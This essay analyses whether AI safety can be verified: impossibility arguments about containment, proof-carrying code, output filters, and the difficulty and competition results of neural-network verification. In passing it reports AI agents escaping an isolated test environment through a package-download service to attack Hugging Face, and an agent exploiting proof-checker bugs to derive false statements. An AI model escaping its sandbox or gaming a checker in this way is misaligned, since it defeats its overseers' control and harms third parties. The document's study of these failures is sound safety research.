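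Neither impossibility result applies once there is a time limit. We can compute Kᵗ by running every program up to the relevant length for *t* steps, and the record of an unsuccessful search is a proof that no short, fast program exists. But there are about 2ⁿ programs to try, so the search is infeasible for *n* = 100,000.

Whether there is a much faster way is a central question in cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because recovering the primes from the product appears to be hard for ordinary computers. Secure private-key encryption and digital signatures are possible only if one-way functions exist, and nobody has proved that they do. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is "mildly hard-on-average", meaning that every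 efficient algorithm, even one that makes random choices, gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a small share of random strings. That share may shrink as strings get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some polynomial in the length.

One half of the proof starts from pseudorandom generators, which cryptographers can build from any one-way function. A generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. The long string has low Kᵗ because the seed and the generator quickly reproduce it, whereas coin tosses almost always have high Kᵗ. A fast program that always computed Kᵗ correctly could therefore tell the two apart, contradicting the generator's definition. Liu and Pass needed a more careful construction to handle programs that are sometimes wrong.

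The other half uses a function that takes a program, runs it for *t* steps, and outputs the result and the program's length. Reversing this function means finding a program of a given length that prints a given string. Anyone who could nearly always do this could try each length in turn and find Kᵗ for nearly every string. So if Kᵗ is hard to compute, the function must be hard to reverse.

By contrast, it is easy to make a good guess at Kᵗ. Almost all strings are incompressible, so answering "*n*" for every *n*-bit string is nearly always close. Liu and Pass show that if Kᵗ is mildly hard to compute exactly, it is also hard to do even slightly better than this guess. The difficulty lies in spotting the rare strings that have a short description. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) relates one-way functions to compression itself, showing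 that they exist if and only if some source of strings that a computer can sample from efficiently is hard on average to compress almost optimally.

A short, fast description can therefore exist without anyone being able to find it. Assuming that one-way functions exist, *The program is still there* (2026) constructs strings of *N* bits that all have a fast program of about √*N* bits, although no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of *N*/2 bits. In these proportions, a million-bit string would have a fast program of about a thousand bits, but an efficient search would almost certainly fail to find even one of 500,000 bits. The strings come from a pseudorandom generator, which is designed to hide its seed, and the proof gives no reason to think that training produces weights like these.

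## First check: is the claim about one system or every system?

The mathematics in Alfonseca and colleagues' paper is short and correct. The dispute about it is over which machines it covers.

### The harming problem

Alfonseca and colleagues start from a best case. Engineers have locked a superintelligent machine away where it can't hurt anyone, and experts now have to decide whether to let it out. Containing it takes two routines. `Harm(R, D)` takes a program R and its input D, which represents the state of the world, and returns whether running R on D would harm humans. `Control(R, D)` calls `Harm` and runs R only if the answer is no. `Control` is trivial to write once `Harm` exists, so containment depends on whether `Harm` can be written.

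The proof that nobody can write `Harm` uses this program:

```
program HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on input I
    harm humans
```

T can be any Turing machine and I any input for it. Since T is cut off from the outside world, `HaltHarm` harms humans if and only if T stops on I, so a working `Harm` would decide the halting problem.

This is the same reduction as the one for the assistant that must never delete everything, but that proof needed a new assistant for every program P. `HaltHarm` is a single fixed program, and only its input changes. Undecidability can therefore affect one system, if that system accepts any program as input. The undecidable question is then which inputs lead to harm. We can still easily tell that `HaltHarm` isn't safe on all inputs, because some Turing machines stop immediately.

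The paper moves from arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program. It also assumes that the superintelligent machine's input includes everything a universal machine could be asked to run, and that its programming language contains an operation that harms humans. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that such a machine is in effect a superset of all Turing machines, and conclude that containment is incomputable.

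They also discuss the objection that engineers already verify software. They reply that verification works only for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs", such as those used in train scheduling. They think a machine restricted in this way would be no use against epidemics, poverty or climate change.

### What the paper concedes and what the press reported

The 2016 preprint by Alfonseca and colleagues says that containment is impossible in principle. The 2021 journal version narrows this to "total containment" and explains that Turing's result leaves many individual programs predictable. It adds that approximate solutions are possible, though even in the best case they would have a small but positive error rate.

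That last concession is still too pessimistic, because a verifier that is allowed to answer "don't know" can have an error rate of zero among the machines it approves.

The Max Planck Society's press release was less careful. It announced that the team had shown it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, explained in the release that a containment algorithm might get stuck. Its operators would then not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had already stopped the harmful AI, which would make it unusable. But the operators could set a deadline of, say, a week, and keep the machine contained if the algorithm hasn't approved it by then. This would leave some harmless machines contained forever, but it would never release a harmful one as long as the algorithm approves only harmless machines.

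### The reply from Cambridge

CSER published its response on 25 February 2021 because many popular summaries had presented the paper as refuting the idea that complex AI can be designed without unintended consequences. If that were right, it would be a reason to take resources away from formal verification and AI safety research.

The reply is that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, while developers have to deal with only one, which they choose themselves. Engineers predict what their code will do every day, and researchers have even proved that an operating system was correctly implemented. According to CSER, it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Developers can also write their programs in ways that make them easier to verify.

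In a forum thread titled *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, one of the reply's co-authors wrote that the argument "proves too much", since it would imply that nobody can show anything about any program. Another participant pointed to programming languages such as Coq, whose automatic checks accept only programs that are certain to stop. These checks also reject some programs that would have stopped, which the programmer then has to rewrite.

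This addresses the theorem but not the assumption that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER answers that developers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. It also points out that people can run any program, given pencil and paper. Turing said this about people, and Alfonseca and colleagues quote him to support their assumption. But people choose their calculations for reasons, so this ability doesn't make them unpredictable in principle.

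The assumption can also be resisted because it combines universality with access to a harmful operation. Consider an interpreter for a full programming language that has no instruction for deleting files and no access to the disk. It can compute anything any computer can, yet it never deletes a file, whatever program it runs. So universality alone doesn't make safety undecidable. The arbitrary program must also be able to reach the harmful operation. Engineers can put file deletion out of reach, but not harm in general, because a machine that only prints text might still persuade someone to do something harmful, a danger that Alfonseca and colleagues discuss.

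The Cambridge reply is enough for two of the four assistants, the single-answer network and the loop with a step limit. Each is one fixed program that can't run others without limit, so the theorem gives no reason to think that proving it safe is impossible. A proof may still take too much work to be practical, or may never be found. CSER itself warns that AI systems may be hard to predict in practice, and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

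### Agents that run code they write or receive

The advice "don't execute arbitrary subroutines" is hard to follow for an agent whose job is to write and execute code. Its developers can choose the agent's own program carefully, but they can't choose every script that it will write or that a user will paste in.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies this situation. An assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has unlimited time, but must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in a finite number of steps. The paper considers three rules:

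- The program must never perform a forbidden operation.
- What it publishes must not depend on a secret.
- It must eventually answer every request.

For the first rule, checkable evidence can expose every unsafe program but can't clear every safe one. The other two rules are harder to check, because no system of checkable evidence covers exactly the programs that comply or exactly those that don't. With secrets, for example, two outputs that have matched so far may differ later, and an observer can't tell whether an output has ended or is just slow.

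One example is a script that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. A version for our assistant would delete everything instead. That version is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and Pérez-Acle lists the conjecture as still open in November 2026. No gatekeeper can currently certify the script as harmless, even though it is short and easy to read.

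If the fourth assistant runs whatever script it gets, we can easily tell that it could delete everything, because a user can paste in a command to do so. Deciding which scripts are dangerous is hard, and it has to be done again for every new script. The counter-reply to CSER is therefore right that careful design of the agent's own code doesn't settle what the scripts will do.

### Running only code that arrives with a proof

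But the gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every script. Pérez-Acle shows that it only needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and excludes every forbidden one. The list can omit other safe programs. Linux computers already use such a gatekeeper for eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the core of the operating system. It admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest. With proof-carrying code, another scheme, the supplier of a program must also supply a proof that it is safe, and the recipient only has to check the proof.

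Suppose our fourth assistant's network writes a script and a formal proof that the script never issues the deletion command. A separate checker goes through the proof line by line. If every line follows from the earlier ones, the computer runs the script. Otherwise it discards the script, and the network can try again. Checking always finishes because a proof has finitely many lines. Finding a proof can be much harder, but the network does that, and AI systems have become good at it. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, many with proofs that a computer can check.

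*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) discusses that release and one other event. In logic, a Π₁ statement has the form "every case passes some mechanical check", and a Σ₁ statement has the form "at least one case passes". "This script never deletes everything" is a Π₁ statement about unlimited steps and inputs. A finite proof can still establish it, usually using an invariant, which is a property that holds when the program starts, still holds after every step the program can take, and rules out a violation. For example, a script that tidies a folder might have the invariant "every command so far has affected only this folder". The proof has to show that no single step breaks the invariant, so nobody needs to check every possible run.

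With this design, developers can prove that the whole assistant never deletes everything, even though it runs scripts nobody has seen in advance. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, because the assistant runs a script the network proposes only if the script is certified.

The drawback is that the assistant will refuse some safe scripts. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one for any sound checker. The script searches through all possible certificates for one that certifies the script itself, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound checker can't certify this script, since doing so would make it unsafe. The search therefore never succeeds, so the script is safe but never approved. Such a script can be short. In tests with four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, it was less than 1,000 characters longer than the checker. But a customer who wants a folder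 tidied doesn't need such a script, so refusing it doesn't affect them.

A proof also leaves some risks in place. Kang and Kim list four conditions on which any safety proof depends:

- The checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The underlying mathematical theory is consistent.
- The formal specification captures what people mean by safety.
- The deployed system can do nothing that the mathematical model of it can't.

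Such failures happen. In 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed several bugs that let it accept invalid proofs. An OpenAI agent had used one of these bugs to derive a false statement in two different ways.

The last condition matters in the other event that Kang and Kim discuss. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They got out through a service for downloading software packages, which they also used to send requests to other servers. OpenAI had tested the environment, but Kang and Kim argue that even a valid safety proof would not have prevented the escape if the proof's model had represented the service only as a download channel. Our assistant has a similar weakness if the specification covers the command "delete all files" but the computer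 also has a command for reformatting the disk.

### Building the guarantee into the system

Melo and colleagues also conclude, from their own version of the impossibility proof, that developers should build the guarantee into an AI from the start instead of trying to verify an arbitrary finished model.

Suppose a verifier V can tell whether any given model always satisfies the judge function. An adversary can then build a model that contains a copy of V and runs it on the model's own code. If V returns "aligned", then for at least one input the model produces an output the judge rejects. If V returns "misaligned", the model produces only approved outputs. V is wrong in both cases. As with `contrary`, however, only the verifier inside the model is certain to misclassify it, and no developer has to build such a model.

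The constructive half of the paper starts with a finite set of models that provably have the desired property and a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Every system built from these also has the property, so there are infinitely many provably aligned systems. For example, a network with a finite number of layers always stops, because each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic.

Other properties don't always carry over so easily. If two components never output "delete all files" on their own, but one outputs "delete" and the other outputs "all files", an operation that joins their outputs produces the forbidden command. Joining outputs therefore can't be a permitted operation, and each operation needs its own proof that it preserves the property.

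#### The output filter

For models that always stop, Melo and colleagues propose a simpler method, in which the system runs the judge function on each output before acting on it. If the judge function accepts the output, the system uses it; otherwise, the system substitutes a default output that the function is known to accept. The final output therefore always passes the check, and nobody has to analyse the model.

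This works for the single-answer network. Whenever the network picks "delete all files", the software replaces the command with "finished". The assistant as a whole will therefore never issue the delete command, even if the network has billions of weights that nobody understands.

The method assumes that the judge is a program that always finishes with the right answer. This is reasonable if the judge only has to check for one exact string. Nobody has such a program for judging harm to humans, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. Companies do use filters to block harmful outputs, but these are trained classifiers, which can make mistakes. The method also needs a safe default for every situation. Doing nothing is always an option for an office assistant, but not for a self-driving car in the middle of a bend.

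If the output is a script, the filter runs into the original problem, because no program can decide for every possible script whether it ever issues the deletion command. The filter could accept only scripts that come with a proof that they never issue it, but this is the same approach as the proof-carrying assistant.

#### What loops do to the guarantee

Melo and colleagues warn that a model that always stops may lose its guarantees when a developer puts it in a loop, which is how most agents work. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, possibly forever. If the judge receives the loop's result only when the loop ends, it receives nothing from a loop that never ends. Some techniques deliberately make models run longer, for example by suppressing the model's signal that it has finished thinking and adding the word "Wait".

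A judge that sees every step can still fail, because it may approve each action without considering their combined effect. Suppose the loop with a step limit can also delete single files. Over 500 rounds, it could delete 500 files one at a time and empty a small disk without using the forbidden command. To prevent this, the judge would have to look at the whole history of commands.

Melo and colleagues suggest two ways to make sure that a loop ends. One is a counter outside the model, which works whatever the model does. The other is to give the AI an objective in which the penalty for running longer eventually exceeds any possible reward. The second way is much weaker because it works only if the AI pursues the objective it was given, and the paper proves that whether an AI does so is undecidable for arbitrary systems.

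The paper contains no experiments, and Melo and colleagues say it restates established theorems. They plan to apply the method to language models in future work.

### Yampolskiy's broader case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has a broader argument against verification. It doesn't assume that a single method must work on every program, so pointing out that developers only need to verify one program doesn't answer it.

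Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, starts with mathematical proofs, which we can trust only as much as we trust whoever checked them. Checkers, whether people or programs, make mistakes, so each one needs another to check it. The chain usually ends with a human, whose mind nobody can verify. Further checks make it more likely that the proof is correct, but never certain. Verifying software is a form of proof checking, so the same is true of programs. AI is even harder to verify because it learns and acts in situations its designers didn't foresee. Yampolskiy quotes Gerwin Klein, who helped verify the operating system kernel seL4, as saying that if a system can behave in truly unexpected ways, "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe".

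Yampolskiy (2022) adds an argument about the burden of proof in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*. He says computer scientists normally check that a problem can be solved before they invest in solving it, but nobody has shown that humans can control highly capable AI. He also argues that making AI safer is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

Assurance about any particular system is only ever probable, a more capable system will meet more situations that nobody anticipated, and even a small chance of failure is unacceptable if the failure would be final. Together, these points make a serious case that people who want to build such a system should first have to show that they can control it.

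The endless chain of checkers is real, but no more of a problem for AI than for anything else. It applies equally to Pythagoras' theorem, and Yampolskiy admits in the acknowledgements that it applies to the paper's argument. The 2022 paper also grants that a simple program for playing noughts and crosses can be verified and is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". If so, verification must become impossible somewhere between that program and a superintelligence. The chain of checkers can't show where, because it is the same for both.

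Doubt about a proof is also different from a failure rate. If an assistant deletes everything once in a million requests, we should expect about ten disasters in ten million requests. If its safety proof instead has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a mistake, the chance that such a mistake ever causes a disaster is at most one in a million, however many requests the assistant handles.

Klein's remark is true of a system whose behaviour is unexpected in every respect, but a system can be unpredictable in most ways and still be reliable in one. For example, we know the filtered assistant won't issue the command its filter blocks, even though we may have no idea which command it will choose next.

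The replies don't refute the argument about the burden of proof, because none of them shows that anyone could verify a superintelligence. But that argument is about who should have to prove what before anyone builds one, and the halting problem doesn't strengthen it.

### The argument in recent papers

Researchers were still using the undecidability argument in November 2026, some more carefully than others. Pérez-Acle, who builds on Alfonseca and colleagues' reduction, applies it only to claims about "all programs" and states that the theorems do not show that deployed agents fail. The usual conditions for applying the theorems to a real system are unrestricted programs, unlimited running time and a rule about behaviour. Pérez-Acle adds the condition that every verdict must rest on evidence that a machine can check.

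Kang and Kim prove that safety checking remains undecidable even when an AI, however good, suggests what the checker should try. With any computable limit on the number of attempts, the checker and AI together will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. Kang and Kim add that a particular program can still have a safety proof, and they call the opposite conclusion a misreading.

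*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) is harder to classify. The title is sweeping, but Großmann describes the verification results as worst-case results that don't make every restricted system hard to verify. Großmann then cites Alfonseca and colleagues as having shown that, for sufficiently expressive systems, it is undecidable whether an action will cause harm at runtime. This overstates their theorem, which is about predicting everything an arbitrary program will do on a given input, whereas a monitor that blocks one exact command doesn't have to predict anything.

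*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026), a paper for university teachers, correctly states Rice's theorem for arbitrary programs. Within a few sentences, it drops that limit, applies the theorem to content moderation, code review and the verification of aligned AI, and concludes that guarantees in these areas "can never be total". That is true of a guarantee that covers every possible program, but one about a single filtered assistant and a single command can be total.

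Another paper from 2026, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, moves from a claim about all programs to a claim about each system. It argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. Some questions about a system that can run any program are undecidable, such as which inputs will make it stop. But other questions about the same system can be easy to answer, such as whether the interpreter that has no way to delete a file will ever delete one.

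Noetic Engines' blog post *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023) makes the same mistake. The post claims that it is mathematically impossible to guarantee that a language model will never advocate violence. The proof uses the same reduction, with a model built to advocate violence if a simulated machine stops. This shows that no test can work for every possible language model, but it leaves open whether the guarantee could be proved for a particular one. The post also concedes that most alignment researchers are not trying to build an AI that never behaves badly.

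Dougherty's paper overstates its case, but it includes a good exercise in which students look for products whose advertised claims, taken literally, would require deciding a semantic property of arbitrary programs. The claim that a scanner recognises all malicious code with no false alarms would qualify, but a company's claim that its assistant will never issue one particular command would not.

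## Second check: is the system finite, and what does checking it cost?

The undecidability proofs need unlimited time, memory or inputs. A network with fixed weights, fixed numerical precision and a maximum input length has limits on all three, so questions about its behaviour are decidable. The obstacle is then how long it takes to answer them.

### Trying every input

The single-answer network reads a request of at most 1,000 characters. With 100 possible characters, there are about 10^2000 possible requests. A checker can run the network on each of them and note whether it ever picks "delete all files". The checker always finishes with the right answer, and the same program works for every network of this kind. The same method works for any other property that a computer could compute from a complete table of requests and commands.

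When inputs are numeric, such as sensor readings, the number of values to try depends on their precision. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, whereas a number with unlimited decimal places would have infinitely many.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100, or 10^500, different texts of 100 tokens. A computer testing a billion billion texts every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them.

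*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives the general rule that, in the worst case, a sound black-box verifier has to try a number of inputs proportional to the whole domain. As with the toy threshold system, a safe and an unsafe assistant may differ only on a request that hasn't been tried, so the verifier can't safely approve either.

An engineer who can read the weights may do far better. Suppose the last layer always gives the deletion command a score of 0 and every other command a score of at least 1, and the network picks the command with the highest score. The engineer can then prove, without trying any requests, that the network will never pick deletion.

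Melo and colleagues also object that exhaustively checking a finite computer takes a much bigger computer, which would need an even bigger one to verify it, and so on. But the checker needs only roughly twice the memory. To find out whether a computer with *M* bits of memory ever stops, it can simulate that computer and count the steps up to 2ᴹ, and the counter takes only about *M* more bits. The time required is the larger problem, because it can grow exponentially with *M*. Melo and colleagues suggest about 2⁸⁰ steps as a tractable limit, whereas a memory of one million bits has 2^1,000,000 states.

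The agent that writes and runs its own code is also finite if its computer has a fixed amount of storage and no outside connections. With a one-terabyte disk, it has about 2^8,000,000,000,000 possible states. Its behaviour is decidable in principle, but engineers can't use this in practice, so it makes sense to treat the agent as unbounded.

### Stopping before a deadline

The finite version of the halting problem is whether a program stops within *T* steps. Running the program for *T* steps answers this. No method can always be much faster, for almost the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem.

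Suppose *T* is a trillion, and a routine called `fast` always gives the right answer within half a trillion steps. Another programmer can write this:

```
program contrary:
    if fast(text of contrary, 1,000,000,000,000) = "yes":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

If `fast` returns "yes", `contrary` never stops. If it returns "no", `contrary` stops after little more than half a trillion steps, well before the deadline. Both answers are wrong, so a correct method must take nearly as long on some programs as running them would. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the general version, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. It implies that computers can solve strictly more problems when they have substantially more time.

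A trillion takes only 13 digits to write, and each further digit multiplies the number of steps by ten. The computation needed to answer therefore grows exponentially with the length of the question.

Like the halting theorem, the limit applies to methods that must work for every program. We don't have to run a program that counts down from two trillion, one number per step, to know that it won't finish within a trillion steps.

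The assistant in a loop with a step limit stops after at most 500 rounds, so we can find out what it does with a particular request by running it. The time hierarchy theorem is no obstacle because 500 is such a small number. The difficulty is the number of possible starting requests, which is about 10^2000.

This assistant's behaviour would be decidable even without the counter. The loop keeps only its latest 1,000 characters of text, and the network always outputs the same command for the same text. Within about 10^2000 rounds, the loop would therefore return to an earlier text and repeat itself forever. The counter reduces the number of rounds to check from about 10^2000 to 500.

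### A logic puzzle inside a network

Since a white-box verifier doesn't have to try every input, there might be one that is fast on every network. This is very unlikely, because of a result that Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 and that Agarwal uses for the case of ordinary networks. They showed that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, whose units replace negative totals with zero. (ReLU stands for "rectified linear unit".)

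A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this network ever pick the deletion command?" is such a problem, because the evidence is a request that makes it do so. An NP-complete problem is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for one would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

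The hardness proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, each variable is either 1 (true) or 0 (false), and each rule requires at least one of three conditions to hold. A single ReLU unit is enough to check one rule:

OR(x, y, z) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z)

If all three variables are 0, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one of them is 1, the maximum is 0 and the result is 1. Where a rule needs a variable to be false, we replace *x* with 1 − *x*.

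Suppose one rule requires *x*, *y* or *z* to be true, and another requires *x* to be false, *y* to be false or *z* to be true. A last unit adds the two results, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative total with 0, so the network outputs 1 only if both rules hold. With *x* = 1, *y* = 0 and *z* = 0, both rules give 1 and the network outputs 1. With *x* = 1, *y* = 1 and *z* = 0, the second rule gives 0, so the network outputs 0.

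Networks also accept fractions as inputs. If *x*, *y* and *z* are all 1/3, the OR formula gives 1 although no variable is true. The network therefore needs a second output that detects fractions. It can use the formula *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1), which is 0 when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle then has a solution if and only if some input makes the first output 1 and the second output 0 for every variable.

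A verifier that could quickly answer this question for every network could quickly solve every such puzzle. A puzzle with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible assignments, and each extra variable doubles the number.

NP-completeness is little guide to how hard one network of fixed size is to check, because it concerns how the worst-case checking time grows over an endless family of networks. Trained networks may also be much easier to check than the puzzle networks, and even puzzle networks can be manageable. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that four of the competing tools solved all 100 of the competition's random 3-SAT puzzles, which had up to 100 variables each and were encoded as ReLU networks. That doesn't contradict the theorem, since larger or more carefully chosen puzzles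 could still defeat the tools.

### When transformers can run any program

Most language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in a text. Theorists have proved that some transformers are Turing-complete, and people sometimes conclude from this that Rice's theorem applies to the language models in use.

The proofs require unlimited steps and memory. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so to carry out an arbitrarily long computation it must keep generating text and reading it back. That text serves as its memory, so it must be able to grow without limit. The model's numbers must also become more precise as the text grows, because *b* bits can distinguish only 2ᵇ positions.

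Agarwal combines Rice's theorem and NP-hardness in a single impossibility result, but acknowledges that deployed language models don't meet the conditions for Rice's theorem. They have a maximum text length and finite precision, so NP-hardness is the relevant limit for them. An agent that can execute scripts is different only because it has a computer to run them on. Even a very simple network could start an arbitrary program if someone gave it a button to do so.

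*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows how the difficulty of verification depends on these limits. It studies encoders, transformers that read a text once and return a number instead of generating text. An encoder accepts a text if it returns 1, and the question is whether it accepts any text at all. Many verification tasks contain this question. For example, showing that a filter never accepts a text with a forbidden pattern means showing that no text both contains the pattern and passes the filter.

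| Text length | Numerical precision | Result for encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Grows with the logarithm of the text length | Undecidable |
| At most *n* tokens | Any that a computer can handle | Decidable, but NP-complete or harder |
| Unlimited | Fixed | Decidable, but even harder than NP in general |

It may seem odd that the question can be undecidable for encoders, which always finish. The reason is the same as for the program `patient`, which also answered every request but accepted requests of unlimited size. Sälzer and colleagues' proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which tiles must match their neighbours. The text lists the tiles, and the encoder accepts it if they fit together. Such puzzles can represent the run of any Turing machine, with one row of tiles for each step, so deciding whether some text is a valid tiling would decide halting.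 Each text is finite, but there is no limit on how long it may be. (Trakhtenbrot's theorem in logic likewise shows that a question about finite structures can be undecidable if nothing limits their size.)

The difficulty of the problem with a maximum length *n* depends on how we measure the size of the input. If a limit of 1,000 tokens adds 1,000 to the size, the problem is NP-complete. If it adds only 4, the number of digits in 1,000, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, the exponential counterpart of NP, in which the evidence for a "yes" may be exponentially long. The second case is harder because the text can be exponentially longer than the number that states its maximum length.

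Fixed precision makes the question decidable even when the text can have any length. Sälzer and colleagues showed that it is in NEXPTIME for encoders that mark positions with a pattern that repeats at regular intervals, as is common in practice. For fixed-precision encoders that may mark positions in any way, they proved that it is at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME. By the time hierarchy theorem, no polynomial-time method can solve such a problem, whether or not P = NP.

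The results apply to methods that are automatic, sound and complete for a whole class of encoders. Sälzer and colleagues say that incomplete methods remain possible, and that all existing methods for verifying transformers are incomplete.

### How verifiers avoid trying every case

Incomplete methods usually work by calculating bounds. For example, a network might have one input *x* between 0 and 1 and two units, *p* = max(0, *x*) and *q* = max(0, *x* − 0.5). Its output is *p* − *q*, and an engineer wants to prove that this never exceeds 0.8. Since *p* lies between 0 and 1 and *q* between 0 and 0.5, the output is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is correct but too loose, because *q* is 0.5 when *p* is 1. A verifier that stops here must return "unknown".

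It can also split the problem into two cases. When *x* is at most 0.5, *q* is 0 and the output is *x*. When *x* is above 0.5, the output is *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. The output therefore never exceeds 0.5, so checking two cases proves the property for infinitely many values of *x*.

A ReLU network always breaks down into such cases, because each unit either passes on its total or outputs 0, and within each case the network is a simple linear formula. Melo and colleagues suggest checking these cases instead of every input. But each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. The best verifiers calculate bounds for many cases at once and split only where the bounds are too loose. They are complete if they can keep splitting for as long as necessary, but with a time limit they may stop without an answer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*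 (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, because the exact problem is NP-hard.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The annual competition is the best guide to what these tools can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 16 regular sets of problems. The July 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular sets, with 3,373 problems in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), either by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it.

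These are some of the results that Ladner and colleagues report:

| Networks | Parameters | Numbers that can vary in the input | Problems solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators combined with a network that checks the image | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
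| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

Verification of the aircraft networks has improved quickly. Each network has 300 units and advises pilots on which way to turn. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

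Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner solved every problem for a classifier with 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this set is a weak test of whether the proofs are right, because the α,β-CROWN team, which supplied the problems, had removed the images for which its own test attack succeeded. On the traffic sign networks, the winner solved 36 of the 45 problems, all by finding violations, and no tool proved a network safe on any of the 45.

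Whether a network is safe is a semantic property, but how hard safety is to prove depends on how the network is built. One set of problems came from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes.

Most of the problems cover a much smaller set of inputs than a safety guarantee would. In a typical one, the task is to determine whether the classification of a single image can change if every colour value shifts by at most 1/255 of its range. A proof that it can't is useful, but doesn't cover other images. Some problems cover every state of a control system, but these systems take only two to six numbers as input.

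Verification is less advanced for language. The competition's networks for classifying sentences have about 4,000 parameters. Their input is 30 numbers that a separate language model calculates from the sentence, and the verification doesn't cover that language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies bounds for attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, but not for the whole model. If the single-answer network is a large language model, its safety on all 10^2000 requests is decidable, but no current verifier comes close to deciding it from the weights. The output filter from the first check is a much easier way to guarantee that the network never issues a particular exact command.

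Verifiers also make mistakes. A tool lost 150 points for a wrong answer and gained 10 for a right one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid example of a violation, and the winner had one. Vibecheck, in second place, had none. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The organisers eventually want to require a proof whenever a tool reports that no violation exists, so that others can check the answer.

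Rounding is another problem because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic. A computer running a network rounds its numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which it adds them. If an output is extremely close to the limit, a property can hold in exact arithmetic but fail on the computer. One of the tools, PyRAT, can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

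### Does the cost grow exponentially with capability?

Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that AI becomes exponentially harder to prove safe as it becomes more capable. Yao also argues that society will demand ever lower error rates from more powerful systems, and concludes that nobody will be able to verify the systems that most need it. The paper's main diagram shows verification effort rising exponentially with capability, but the curve is illustrative and not based on measurements.

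The theorem behind it is much weaker. Yao takes a logical formula with *m* variables and builds a system that acts safely on an input if the formula is true for that input, and unsafely if it is false. The system is therefore safe on every input if and only if the formula is true for every input. Deciding this is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for problems where a "no" answer has evidence that is easy to check. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the check takes exponential time. Even if P ≠ NP, the time could grow faster than every polynomial and still more slowly than an exponential.

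Yao also says the barrier persists when we tolerate some errors, but the proof covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, where *m* is the number of input bits. There are 2ᵐ possible inputs, so if all are equally likely, a single bad input gives an error rate of 2⁻ᵐ. A rate below that means no errors.

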